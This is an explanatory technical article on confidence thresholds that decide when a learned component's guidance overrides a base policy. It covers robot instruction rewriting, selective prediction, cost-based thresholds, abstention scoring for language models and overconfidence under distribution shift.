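# Confidence thresholds for intervention in learned controllers

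## What a gated controller is

A gated controller is an automatic decision system in which a learned component proposes changes to an existing behaviour, and a proposal takes effect only when its score is high enough. Otherwise the existing behaviour, which can run by itself, continues unchanged. Engineers build such systems for question answering, code generation, recommendation, medical triage and robotics, usually because the learned component helps on average but does damage in some cases. Chow formalised the underlying idea, the option of rejecting an input, in 1970.

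### The parts

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and a typed instruction, such as "put the orange bowl on top of the microwave and close the door", into motor commands for a robot. Two instructions with the same meaning can produce quite different movements. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, therefore put a second network in front of the VLA. Every few steps, this network uses the current camera view to write a new instruction for the next stage of the job, such as "pick up the orange bowl". The VLA itself is frozen, meaning it is not retrained.

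The arm running on the person's original sentence is the *base policy*, where a policy is any rule that maps a situation to an action. The rewritten instructions are the *guidance*. Guidance can fail for reasons that have little to do with its wording. The VLA may not respond to language on some tasks, or it may lack the skill. A robot that can only pick things up and put them down will not pour from a cup, however the instruction is phrased. New instructions can then make the arm fail at a task it would have completed with the original sentence.

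So the system needs a *trust score*. Jeong and colleagues train a small extra network, the improvement head, to predict from the first camera image and the original instruction how much the arm's success rate will change if the guidance takes over. This change is the success rate with the rewritten instructions minus the success rate with the original instruction, in the same setting. Training examples for such a score take a lot of work to collect, because someone has to run the arm many times with the original instruction and many times with the rewritten ones. In simulation, the team ran each candidate sequence of instructions 25 times, kept the best eight, and ran those another 75 times each.

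The *threshold* is the score above which guidance goes through, and the score and threshold together make up the *gate*. Jeong and colleagues raise the threshold above zero, based on held-out trials, because a positive score predicts a gain but the prediction can be wrong. A higher threshold means fewer interventions, and an infinite one means none.

*Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same parts for a predictor that has lost some of its inputs, such as a heart-trace classifier that receives fewer leads than it did in training. One module proposes a correction to the frozen prediction, and a separate module decides whether to apply it. The separation matters because a correction that lowers the average error can still worsen an individual prediction. If the held-out data cannot support any finite threshold,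 the procedure sets the threshold to infinity, which leaves the original predictions unchanged.

The *default* is what happens when the gate stays closed. For the arm, the base policy continues with the original sentence. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, studies systems that rank items or cases, where the default may be a plain popularity ranking or a manual review. In selective prediction, the default is to give no answer. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, describe a setup in which a model produces an answer and a confidence, and the system gives the answer only if the confidence reaches the threshold. The share of questions it answers is its *coverage*, which corresponds to a controller's *intervention rate*, the share of decisions at which the gate opens.

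A moving machine can rarely abstain. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that a robot must always choose some action. When a delivery drone's object detector becomes unreliable, the drone has to land or fly on in a degraded mode, and landing on a busy road is itself hazardous.

### Four outcomes

Before each task, the gate either opens or stays closed, and the guidance would either help or harm the arm. Jeong and colleagues label the four combinations with terms from detection tests, with "positive" meaning that the gate opens.

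| | Gate opens | Gate stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance would help | Helpful intervention (true positive) | Missed benefit (false negative) |
| Guidance would harm | Harmful intervention (false positive) | Correct restraint (true negative) |

The counts in this table have to come from trials that run the arm both with and without guidance, because watching the deployed arm shows only one of the two outcomes. *CoGate* (2026), a system for generating secure code, makes this kind of comparison. A small security model advises a larger base model that writes the code. At each step where the adviser's confidence passes the threshold, *CoGate* forks the program into parallel continuations, one of which uses the base model's own choice. The continuations share their random seeds, so the difference in their final scores is a fair measure of the advice's effect.

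Guidance often changes nothing, so ties also have to be classified. *CoGate* puts them in a neutral category. Jeong and colleagues count a tie as not harmful, which puts it in the upper row of the table. Pham and colleagues call an intervention harmful only if it raises the error by more than a stated tolerance. These choices affect which row a case falls in, so two systems can have different reported rates of harm for the same behaviour.

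The phrase "rate of harm" is a second source of confusion. In an invented set of 100 tasks for the arm, guidance would help on 80 and harm on 20. The gate opens on 45 of the tasks where guidance would help and on 5 of those where it would harm.

- Of the tasks where guidance would harm, the gate opened on 5 in 20, or 25%. This is the false positive rate, the quantity that Jeong and colleagues set out to limit.
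- Of all tasks, 5 in 100 ended in a harmful intervention, or 5%. Pham and colleagues limit this joint rate.
- Of the interventions that took place, 5 in 50 did harm, or 10%. A person standing beside the arm, watching guidance take over, would probably care most about this figure.

All three describe one gate on one set of tasks. A promise of "at most 5% harm" means little until the denominator is known.

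### Why a closed gate protects performance

The case for gating rests on a short piece of algebra. Let Y₀ be the outcome of a task under the base policy, Y₁ the outcome with guidance, and g a variable that equals 1 when the gate opens and 0 when it stays closed. The outcome of the gated system is then Y₀ + g(Y₁ − Y₀). Averaging over tasks gives

performance = base performance + intervention rate × average gain where the gate opened.

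In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) derives the second term for language-model systems that may replace a first answer with another. When every outcome is either right or wrong, the term equals the share of tasks where the gate turned a failure into a success, minus the share where it turned a success into a failure. Sethi calls these gated recoveries and gated harms.

To apply the formula to the invented tasks, suppose that guidance raises the arm's success rate from 40% to 80% on the 80 tasks where it helps and lowers it from 90% to 30% on the other 20. The base policy then succeeds on half of all tasks. The gate opened on 50 tasks. Guidance raised the success rate by 40 percentage points on 45 of them and lowered it by 60 points on the other 5, for an average gain of 30 points. Multiplying this gain by the intervention rate of one half gives 15 points, so the gated arm succeeds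 65% of the time.

As the intervention rate shrinks, so does the second term, and performance returns to that of the base policy however bad the guidance is. If the gate opens on 2% of tasks, the success rate can fall by at most 2 percentage points, even if every intervention ruins a task that would have gone well. Engineers call this graceful degradation. The bound assumes that the worst outcome is an ordinary failure. If one bad instruction can break the arm, the possible loss per intervention is larger and the bound loosens in proportion. The bound also only limits losses relative to the base policy, so it does not make the system safe if the base policy is unsafe.

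The same arithmetic limits the benefit, so a gate that opens on 2% of tasks can add at most 2 points. Withholding guidance can even lose more successes than it saves. In the invented example, an arm with no gate, which followed the guidance on every task, would succeed 70% of the time, five points better than the gated one. The gate avoided 9 points of harm on the 15 tasks where it rightly stayed closed but lost 14 points of benefit on the 35 where it should have opened.

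The identity is exact when the gate makes one decision per episode (one complete attempt at a task). The arm meets this condition because the improvement head scores only the opening scene, and the gate then allows or blocks the guidance for the whole episode, even though the guidance issues many instructions.

The effect of a gate that can open at any step is harder to measure. Suppose guidance takes over briefly, the gripper grasps the bowl by its rim, and the gate closes. The base policy must now place a bowl held at an angle it would never have produced itself. If it drops the bowl, the failure happens while the gate is closed, so adding up the gains at the steps where the gate opened will miss it. Sethi therefore compares the outcomes of whole episodes when judging multi-step agents, and does not treat runs as matched pairs once they have reached different states.

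The identity is therefore only an approximation for step-by-step gates when its terms are measured step by step. A cruder guarantee still holds, because an episode in which the gate never opens is a base-policy episode. The success rate cannot fall by more than the share of episodes in which the gate opens at least once. That share can be much larger than the intervention rate. A gate that opens with 1% probability at each step, independently of other steps, will open at least once in about 40% of 50-step episodes.

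### Two kinds of gate

Gated controllers differ in what their confidence score measures. Some gates open when the guidance looks reliable. *CoGate*, for example, uses the security adviser's confidence in its own proposal. Other gates open when the base policy looks likely to fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) attach a small language model as a critic to an agent that carries out multi-step tasks. When the critic puts the probability of failure above 0.6, the system either undoes the agent's last action and lets it retry, or adds a warning to what the agent reads next. The critic estimates the chance of failure without intervention but doesn't estimate whether undoing the action would reduce it.

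Both kinds of gate can open when guidance lowers the success rate. Suppose the microwave is almost out of reach, so the arm succeeds 20% of the time on the original sentence and 10% with guidance. A gate that predicts failure will open because failure is likely, but the guidance makes it more likely. On an easy task, where the arm succeeds 95% of the time alone and 90% with guidance, a gate that measures the reliability of the guidance will open and lower the success rate by five points. The decision should depend on the difference between the two success rates, which neither gate measures.

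Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove this for cascades. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute handles each input first and may pass it to one that uses more. The usual rule passes an input on when the first model's confidence is low, so it is a failure-predicting gate. The best possible rule passes an input on when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the penalty set for the extra call.

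The usual rule does just as well if sorting inputs by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as sorting them by the difference between the two models' chances. This happens, for example, when the second model is equally accurate on every input. The rule fails when the second model is a specialist, excellent on some classes and close to guessing on the rest. The first model may well be unsure about an input outside that specialty, and passing it on makes an error more likely.

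Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, make the corresponding point for cases where the default is a person. A model that detects melanoma might pass doubtful cases to a doctor. If it is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, a rule based only on its confidence will pass those cases on. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Their remedy, *learning to defer*, trains the model and its passing rule together to reduce the errors of the whole system, including the doctor's.

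Designers have a practical reason to use only the first model's confidence instead of comparing it with the second's. A cascade would have to run the second model on every input to read its confidence, which would use up the computation the cascade was meant to save. The arm's improvement head avoids this problem by learning to predict the difference directly from the opening scene, but training it requires many paired trials.

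### Distribution shift

Every learned part of a gated controller is trained on examples. The *distribution* is the mix of situations those examples came from, including how often each kind occurred. *Distribution shift* means that the controller meets a different mix in use, and inputs far from the training examples are *out of distribution*. For the arm, the shift might come from new clutter on the table, a moved camera, or a request in unfamiliar words.

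Sinha and colleagues sort shifts by what has changed. A drone whose vision system learned from daytime pictures and now flies at night sees the same kinds of objects, but they look different. A pedestrian detector taken to a country with more pedestrians sees familiar kinds of images, but more of them contain pedestrians. As a drone's motors wear out, the same command produces a different movement, so what the model learned is no longer true. A robot can also cause the shift itself. If engineers collect data by flying a drone slowly and cautiously, and the drone then flies aggressively, its speed takes it into situations that the data never covered.

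There is no agreed test for when an input counts as out of distribution, and the guidance on such an input can still be right. Kamath and colleagues reject abstaining on every unfamiliar question as too conservative, because models answer a fair number of them correctly. Models also make errors without any distribution shift, on rare inputs that the training set barely covered.

It also matters which part of a gated controller an input is unfamiliar to. The base policy, the guidance and the trust score may all have learned from different data, and the threshold comes from yet another dataset. Jeong and colleagues trained their guidance in a simulated scene with an altered background and camera angle, so that scene is familiar to the guidance but unfamiliar to the VLA that serves as the base policy. The reverse is true in the VLA's original scene.

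The performance identity holds under any shift because it is only arithmetic, but a shift can change the numbers that go into it. If the trust score runs too high in an unfamiliar kitchen, a gate that opened on a tenth of tasks during calibration may open on most of them, and the average gain on the tasks where it opens may turn negative.

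## How the costs of harm and missed benefit set the threshold

A higher threshold prevents some harmful interventions but also some helpful ones. Whether raising it is worthwhile depends on how severe each harm is compared with the size of each benefit.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that guidance will either help or hurt the robot arm on a given task. Helping gains an amount b over the base policy, hurting loses an amount h, and q is the probability of helping. A closed gate scores zero, because the base policy is the reference point. Opening the gate gains, on average,

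qb − (1 − q)h.

This is positive when qb is larger than (1 − q)h. Adding qh to both sides gives q(b + h) > h, so the gate should open when

q > h/(b + h).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of harm to the cost of missed benefit. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 1/2. If the cost of harm is three times as large, the threshold is 3/4, and if it is nine times as large, the threshold is 9/10.

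In the earlier invented example, guidance gained 40 points where it helped and lost 60 where it hurt, so the threshold is 60/(40 + 60), or a 60% chance of helping. Guidance would have helped on 70% of the tasks that the gate blocked. That is above the threshold, so the gate was too strict, which is why the arm did better without the gate.

When guidance often changes nothing, q should be the probability that it helps among the cases where it makes a difference, because ties add neither benefit nor harm. Suppose guidance helps on 10% of tasks, hurts on 2% and makes no difference on the other 88%. Then q is 10/12, or about 83%. A designer who compared the raw 10% with a threshold of 1/2 would withhold guidance that helps five times as often as it hurts.

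### Chow's reject rule

Chow's rule from 1970 applies this reasoning to a classifier that may decline to answer. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, describe his model: the classifier either makes a prediction and incurs a loss for any error, or abstains and incurs a small fixed loss α. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has none, and the classifier's best guess is right with probability p, then the expected loss from answering is 1 − p. This is less than the loss from abstaining when 1 − p < α, so the classifier should answer when p > 1 − α.

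This is the same rule with abstention as the default. A right answer saves the cost of abstaining, so b = α. A wrong answer costs 1 − α more than abstaining, so h = 1 − α. Since b + h = 1, the threshold h/(b + h) is again 1 − α.

If a doctor's review costs a tenth as much as a misdiagnosis, the classifier should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If the review costs at least half as much as a misdiagnosis, a classifier choosing between two diagnoses should never abstain, because the more likely one is always at least 50% likely to be right.

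Chow's rule can use the probability of being right because the penalty for abstaining is the same on every input. A controller's base policy does better on some tasks than on others, so q has to be the probability that guidance improves on the base policy.

### One thousand cases

This hypothetical example compares two settings of one gate on 1,000 cases. The loose setting allows 240 interventions, of which 180 help and 60 harm. The strict setting allows 130 of these 240, of which 120 help and 10 harm. The table gives each setting's total gain over the base policy for four possible costs of a harmful intervention, using the benefit of one helpful intervention as the unit.

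| One harm costs as much as | Best threshold for q | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 benefit | 1/2 | +120 | +110 |
| 2 benefits | 2/3 | +60 | +100 |
| 5 benefits | 5/6 | −120 | +70 |
| 15 benefits | 15/16 | −720 | −30 |

When a harm and a benefit have equal weight, the loose setting does slightly better. When a harm counts five times as much as a benefit, the strict setting gains 120 − 50 = 70, while the loose one loses 300 − 180 = 120, which is worse than giving no guidance. At fifteen times, even the strict setting is worse than no guidance.

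The choice between the settings depends on the 110 interventions that only the loose one allows. Of these, 60 help and 50 harm, so about 55% help. That is above the threshold of 1/2 that applies when a harm is as bad as a missed benefit, but far below the 5/6 that applies when a harm is five times as bad. The strict setting is better when a harm is more than 60/50, or 1.2, times as bad as a missed benefit.

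In the second row of the table, where one harm cancels two benefits, the loose setting still produces a net benefit because its interventions help 75% of the time, which is above the threshold of 2/3. The strict setting produces a larger one, because the interventions that only the loose setting makes help less than 2/3 of the time. A team that checks only whether its interventions are beneficial on average can easily leave its gate too loose.

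All of this assumes that the trust score is a probability. If it is not, a designer can try many cut-offs on held-out cases, add up the benefits and harms at each, and keep the one with the greatest net benefit.

### The risk-coverage curve

Designers often have to compare gates before anyone has agreed on the costs. For predictors that may abstain, the usual tool is the risk-coverage curve, which El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised in 2010. As the confidence threshold falls from its highest value, the curve plots coverage, the share of cases the predictor answers, against risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

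Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, measured such a curve for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. At 98.7% coverage, the model got 23.6% of its answers wrong. A stricter threshold cut the error rate to 9.4% but reduced coverage to 63.7%.

The model went from about 296 answers with 70 errors to about 191 answers with 18 errors, so the stricter threshold removed about 52 wrong answers and 53 right ones. This is an improvement if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, with the break-even point almost exactly where the two are equal.

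The rule for q turns any point on the curve into a value. If t = h/(b + h) is the best threshold, the average gain per case over always abstaining is

(b + h) × coverage × (accuracy − t).

The strict setting in the worked example has a coverage of 0.13 and an accuracy of 12/13. With b = 1 and h = 5, the formula gives a gain of 0.07 per case, or 70 over the 1,000 cases, as in the table. A designer who knows b and h can compute the gain at each point on the curve and choose the point where it is highest.

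### Groups that the average conceals

The curve averages over everyone the system serves. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) plots separate curves for groups within five datasets where models tend to learn shortcuts. In one dataset, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, some of whom have not yet been diagnosed.

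On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained less, or nothing. On MultiNLI, where models judge how two sentences relate, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as the share of all examples answered fell from 100% to 50%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where models identify hair colour in photographs, abstaining more lowered the worst group's accuracy.

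Abstaining can lower accuracy because answers given with very little confidence tend to include similar numbers of right and wrong ones. Suppose a group of 100 people receives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the threshold removes 10 of each. Accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%. In a group that starts with 40 right and 60 wrong, removing 10 of each lowers accuracy from 40% to 37.5%. Jones and colleagues prove more generally that when a group's confidence scores are distributed symmetrically and meet a mild condition on their shape, raising the threshold improves accuracy if the group starts above 50% and worsens it if the group starts below.

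The cost rule fails in such a group because the same score corresponds to a different value of q than it does for other patients. A score of 0.9 might mean a 95% chance of being right for most patients and a 60% chance for those without a tube. With a threshold of 5/6, the gate would open for both groups, but it should open only for the first.

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to minimise error in the worst-performing group instead of average error. Abstention then improved accuracy in that group too. The method needs training data with group labels, which many developers don't have.

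### Scoring rules for language models

Most tests of language models effectively set h to zero. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. The threshold h/(b + h) is then zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models state falsehoods with confidence partly because developers tune them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

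Their remedy is to state a threshold t in the test instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Putting b = 1 and h = t/(1 − t) into the rule gives a threshold of exactly t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't match its own formula.)

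Stating the threshold also makes the test fairer. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher may depend on a number that neither could take into account. If the threshold is stated, a single model can adjust its caution and do well at every setting.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A stated threshold helps only if models act on it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. In the first round, the models had to answer, and the researchers measured confidence from the probabilities each model assigned to the options. They used a separate set of 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities to match observed accuracy.

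In a later round, the researchers told each model to estimate privately the chance that its answer was correct, and to give the answer only if that chance exceeded T percent. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, then fitted a curve to find, for each level of measured confidence, the value of T at which the model abstained half the time. That value would equal the measured confidence if the model followed the instruction exactly.

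All four models abstained more when their confidence was low. GPT-4o, the one analysed most closely, also abstained more as T rose, but it was far too cautious. It abstained half the time when T was roughly 1.8 times its percentage confidence minus 98, which at 80% confidence is a T of only 46. Its switch from answering to abstaining was also gradual.

The other models departed from the instruction differently. Halfway points rose 1.49 times as fast as confidence in Qwen 80B and 0.66 times as fast in Gemma 3 27B, while DeepSeek came close to the ideal slope of 1. Gemma rarely abstained with the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at T = 100.

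The team also changed Gemma's confidence directly by adding to its internal activations a pattern that separated high-confidence questions from low-confidence ones. Pushing confidence from low to high cut the abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. Confidence therefore affects whether this model abstains, even though the model does not apply the stated threshold accurately.

In other experiments, models responded less to the stated stakes, or not at all. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and gain 1 point for a right one. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered nearly every question, even when the questions were very hard.

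Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effects of the threshold's value and the prompt's wording. The main experiment used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Anyone who measured only how often the models abstained would have mistaken the effect of the wording for compliance with the threshold.

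These results may differ because of the models and the set-up. Kumaran and colleagues used larger models than Moon did, multiple-choice questions, and a prompt that spelled out the comparison step by step. Moon also reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, yet at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of Moon's models has more than 32 billion parameters, so newer systems may behave differently.

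Designers can compare the model's confidence with the threshold in ordinary code outside the model, instead of relying on the model to apply the threshold itself. Wang and colleagues did this with the confidence that each model reported. On the hardest benchmark, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale where always abstaining scores 0. All ten models improved but stayed below zero, because the code applied the correct threshold to confidence figures that were far too high.

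### Uncertain costs and inaccurate probabilities

The rule assumes that b and h are known. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the user, and they accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds for testing. A deployed controller's threshold can't be arbitrary, but setting it may not require an exact ratio of harm to benefit. In the 1,000 cases, the strict setting does better than both the loose one and a closed gate whenever one harm counts as much as 1.2 to 12 benefits. A team that can agree only that the ratio is between three and ten therefore has enough information to choose among these three options.

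The harm from a wrong instruction can also differ from case to case. It may waste a minute when the arm is holding a sponge and break something when it is holding a glass. The threshold should therefore be higher for the glass, and a single threshold for both will be too strict for the sponge or too loose for the glass.

The rule also assumes that q is accurate. Suppose a harm is five times as large as a benefit and the trust score is 0.9, so the gate opens. If guidance helps in only 75% of such cases, each intervention loses half a benefit on average (0.75 − 0.25 × 5). The larger the harm relative to the benefit, the less room there is for overconfidence, because the threshold moves closer to 1 and each unexpected failure does more damage.

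Developers can work on the accuracy of a model's stated confidence during training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that rewarding a model only for right answers often makes its confidence less accurate. They added a second term to the reward, the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). On average, this penalty is smallest when the model reports its true chance of being right. The combined reward improved both accuracy and calibration.

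Another option is to correct the score afterwards with labelled examples. Moon asked a 7-billion-parameter model whether its own answers were correct and used the probability it gave to "correct" as the trust score. With a threshold of 0.75 and a penalty of 3 points per error, gating on the raw score lost 0.89 points per question compared with always abstaining. Recalibrating on 100 labelled questions cut the loss to 0.04 points, using 200 turned it into a gain of 0.02, and using all 2,540 raised the gain only to 0.04. A few hundred examples were enough here, but they came from a dataset that also supplied half of the test questions. In another of Moon's tests, recalibrating on one set of quiz questions left the gate worse than always abstaining on a different set.

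## Confidence scores on unfamiliar inputs

A gate protects performance on unfamiliar inputs only if its trust score is low there. Suppose engineers set the robot arm's threshold at 0.9 in one kitchen and then move the arm to another, where guidance helps on 40% of tasks and hurts on the rest. If scores in the new kitchen drop to about 0.4, the gate stays closed and the arm does as well as it would with the original instructions. If scores stay at about 0.95, the gate keeps opening, even with the threshold raised to 0.94, and most interventions do harm.

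A stricter threshold helps when the scores are too high but still in the right order. If harmful guidance in the new kitchen scores 0.93 and helpful guidance scores 0.97, a threshold of 0.95 separates them, but choosing that number requires results from the new kitchen. If both score 0.95, no threshold works. An arm that serves both kitchens also needs the order to hold across them. Otherwise, harmful guidance that scores 0.93 in the new kitchen gets through more easily than helpful guidance that scores 0.91 in the old one. Tests of a trust score under shift must therefore measure how far the scores fall and whether harmful guidance still scores lower than helpful guidance.

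### Why the top probability can rise far from the data

The simplest trust score for a classifier is the probability it gives to its preferred class. The network computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, the top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits:

top probability = 1/(1 + e^(−gap)).

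A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. The formula has no term for whether the training data contained anything like the input.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that in a large family of networks this gap grows without limit as inputs move away from the data. These networks use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the input values.

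The proof relies on multiplying an input by larger and larger factors, which moves it outward along a ray from the origin. Each region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless the two fastest-growing logits grow at the same rate, the gap between them grows in proportion to distance. If the gap starts at zero and grows by 2 per unit, the top probability is 0.88 after one unit and 0.99995 after five.

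The theorem covers almost every direction if no two classes have identical weights in the same region. To test it, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by increasing factors until a network gave some class a probability of 99.9%. The median factor needed was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three other networks.

Most of those multiplied images were not valid pictures, because their pixels exceeded the maximum brightness. On real pictures from unfamiliar datasets, confidence usually fell, but not by enough to separate them reliably from familiar ones. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, had an average top probability of 0.95 on new CIFAR-10 images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. A threshold that let through 95% of the CIFAR-10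 images also let through 78% of the house numbers.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant. Confidence still approaches 1, but farther out. With a divisor of 5, the probability in the example above reaches 0.99995 after 25 units instead of five. Hein and colleagues had more success changing how the network was trained. They added noise images to the training set, altered each one to make the network as confident as possible, and trained the network to give all classes equal probability on the altered images. The share of house numbers that passed the threshold dropped from 78% to 12%. But average confidence on photographs of classrooms did not fall, and multiplying noise by a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence.

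They also proved that radial basis function networks behave in the opposite way. Each class score in such a network is a sum of bumps centred on training examples. Far from every example, all the bumps are close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities and a gate based on the highest probability will close.

### Ensembles, distances and likelihood ratios

Other trust scores are meant to detect unfamiliarity that the top probability misses. A *deep ensemble* trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and uses their disagreement as a warning. A variant that takes less compute, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times with different parts switched off at random. Both measure how much the answer depends on random aspects of training. They fail when the networks make the same mistake, which can easily happen because they all trained on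 the same examples. Far from the data, each ReLU network's predictions continue in straight lines, which may spread apart or stay close together.

A distance score measures how far an input lies from the training examples, usually after the network has converted it into internal features. One version measures the distance to the nearest examples. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures the distance to the average of each class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. The guidance may still be right for an input that is far from the training examples, so a gate based on distance can block guidance that would have helped. The gate can also stay open when an input looks familiar but calls for a new response, as with the drone's worn motors.

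Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, argue that the ideal score is a *likelihood ratio*, which is how common an input is among those the model gets right divided by how common it is among those the model gets wrong. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that if a gate may block only a fixed share of right answers, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones.

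Combined with the model's overall accuracy, the ratio also gives the probability that an answer is right. Suppose a model is right on 80% of inputs, so the odds of a right answer are 4 to 1. For an input that is three times as common among the inputs the model gets right as among those it gets wrong, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%. If a shift lowers the model's overall accuracy to 50%, the same ratio of 3 gives odds of only 3 to 1, or 75%. A threshold chosen before the shift would be too low, even if the ratio were still exact.

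In practice, nobody knows the exact ratio. Heng and Soh show that the top probability ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio if that probability equals the true chance of being right on every input, but shift tends to destroy this property. They instead measure an input's distance to the training examples the model got right and to those it got wrong, and use the difference as the score. They report that their scores, including combinations of this difference with the logit gap, beat earlier ones on image and language tests where the appearance of the inputs changed but the classes did not, such as from photographs to paintings.

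This score can be unreliable where neither group has examples. Suppose there is one feature, and right predictions cluster around 0 and wrong ones around 2, with the same spread. The squared distance to the wrong cluster minus the squared distance to the right one is 4 at the centre of the right cluster. At −50, far from every example, it is 52² − 50² = 204. The gate would assign that input more confidence than any example, as a ReLU classifier might. If the wrong predictions were more spread out than the right ones, the score would fall at long distances instead, so its behaviour there depends on the estimated shapes of the two clusters. A model that makes few mistakes on its training data also provides few examples for estimating the wrong cluster.

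### Engineering predictions under increasing shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares 12 methods, including versions of most of these ideas, on seven datasets. Each method predicts a number, such as the strength of a concrete sample, and gives an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. A gate could use the interval's width as a trust score and open only when the interval is narrow.

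They tested each method at three levels of shift. At the first, the test data came from the same conditions as the training data. At the second, the test data overlapped with the training data but clustered towards one end of the range, such as high temperatures. The third level was severe and included concrete older than any training sample, a power plant in hotter weather than any in its training data, an aircraft engine with a new kind of fault, and an air-quality sensor in its first winter. The table shows how often the intervals from four of the methods contained the true value, averaged over the datasets.

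| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Gaussian process (distance-based) | 93% | 87% | 70% |
| Boosted decision trees (NGBoost) | 88% | 81% | 40% |
| Weighted conformal (likelihood ratio) | 96% | 95% | 88% of the points it answered |

Under severe shift, the ensemble's intervals were generally wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across datasets, but they were still too narrow. A width threshold chosen under the old conditions would therefore accept too many inaccurate predictions. Results from the new conditions might be enough to correct the threshold, although Lawal and colleagues did not test this.

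A Gaussian process predicts from similar training examples and widens its intervals as similarity falls. A formula called the kernel determines how quickly they widen. On data from ship turbines, one kernel produced intervals that contained every true value but were twice as wide as the entire range of outcomes, so a gate that required narrow intervals would never open. Switching to kernels that performed better on held-out data from the training conditions reduced the share of true values inside the intervals to 80%. On data about heating in buildings, the same kind of switch raised that share from 8% to 48%.

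Distance from earlier data can also miss a change in how inputs relate to outputs. The air-quality sensor's winter readings stayed almost entirely within the range seen before, but their relation to the true level of carbon monoxide had changed. The Gaussian process methods did worst here, with intervals that contained the true value 71% to 72% of the time.

Decision trees give the same prediction and interval for every input beyond the edge of their training data. On the heating data, where the test buildings had more glazing than any in training, the tree-based methods' intervals contained the true value only 2% to 4% of the time. A gate based on interval width would not have detected the problem.

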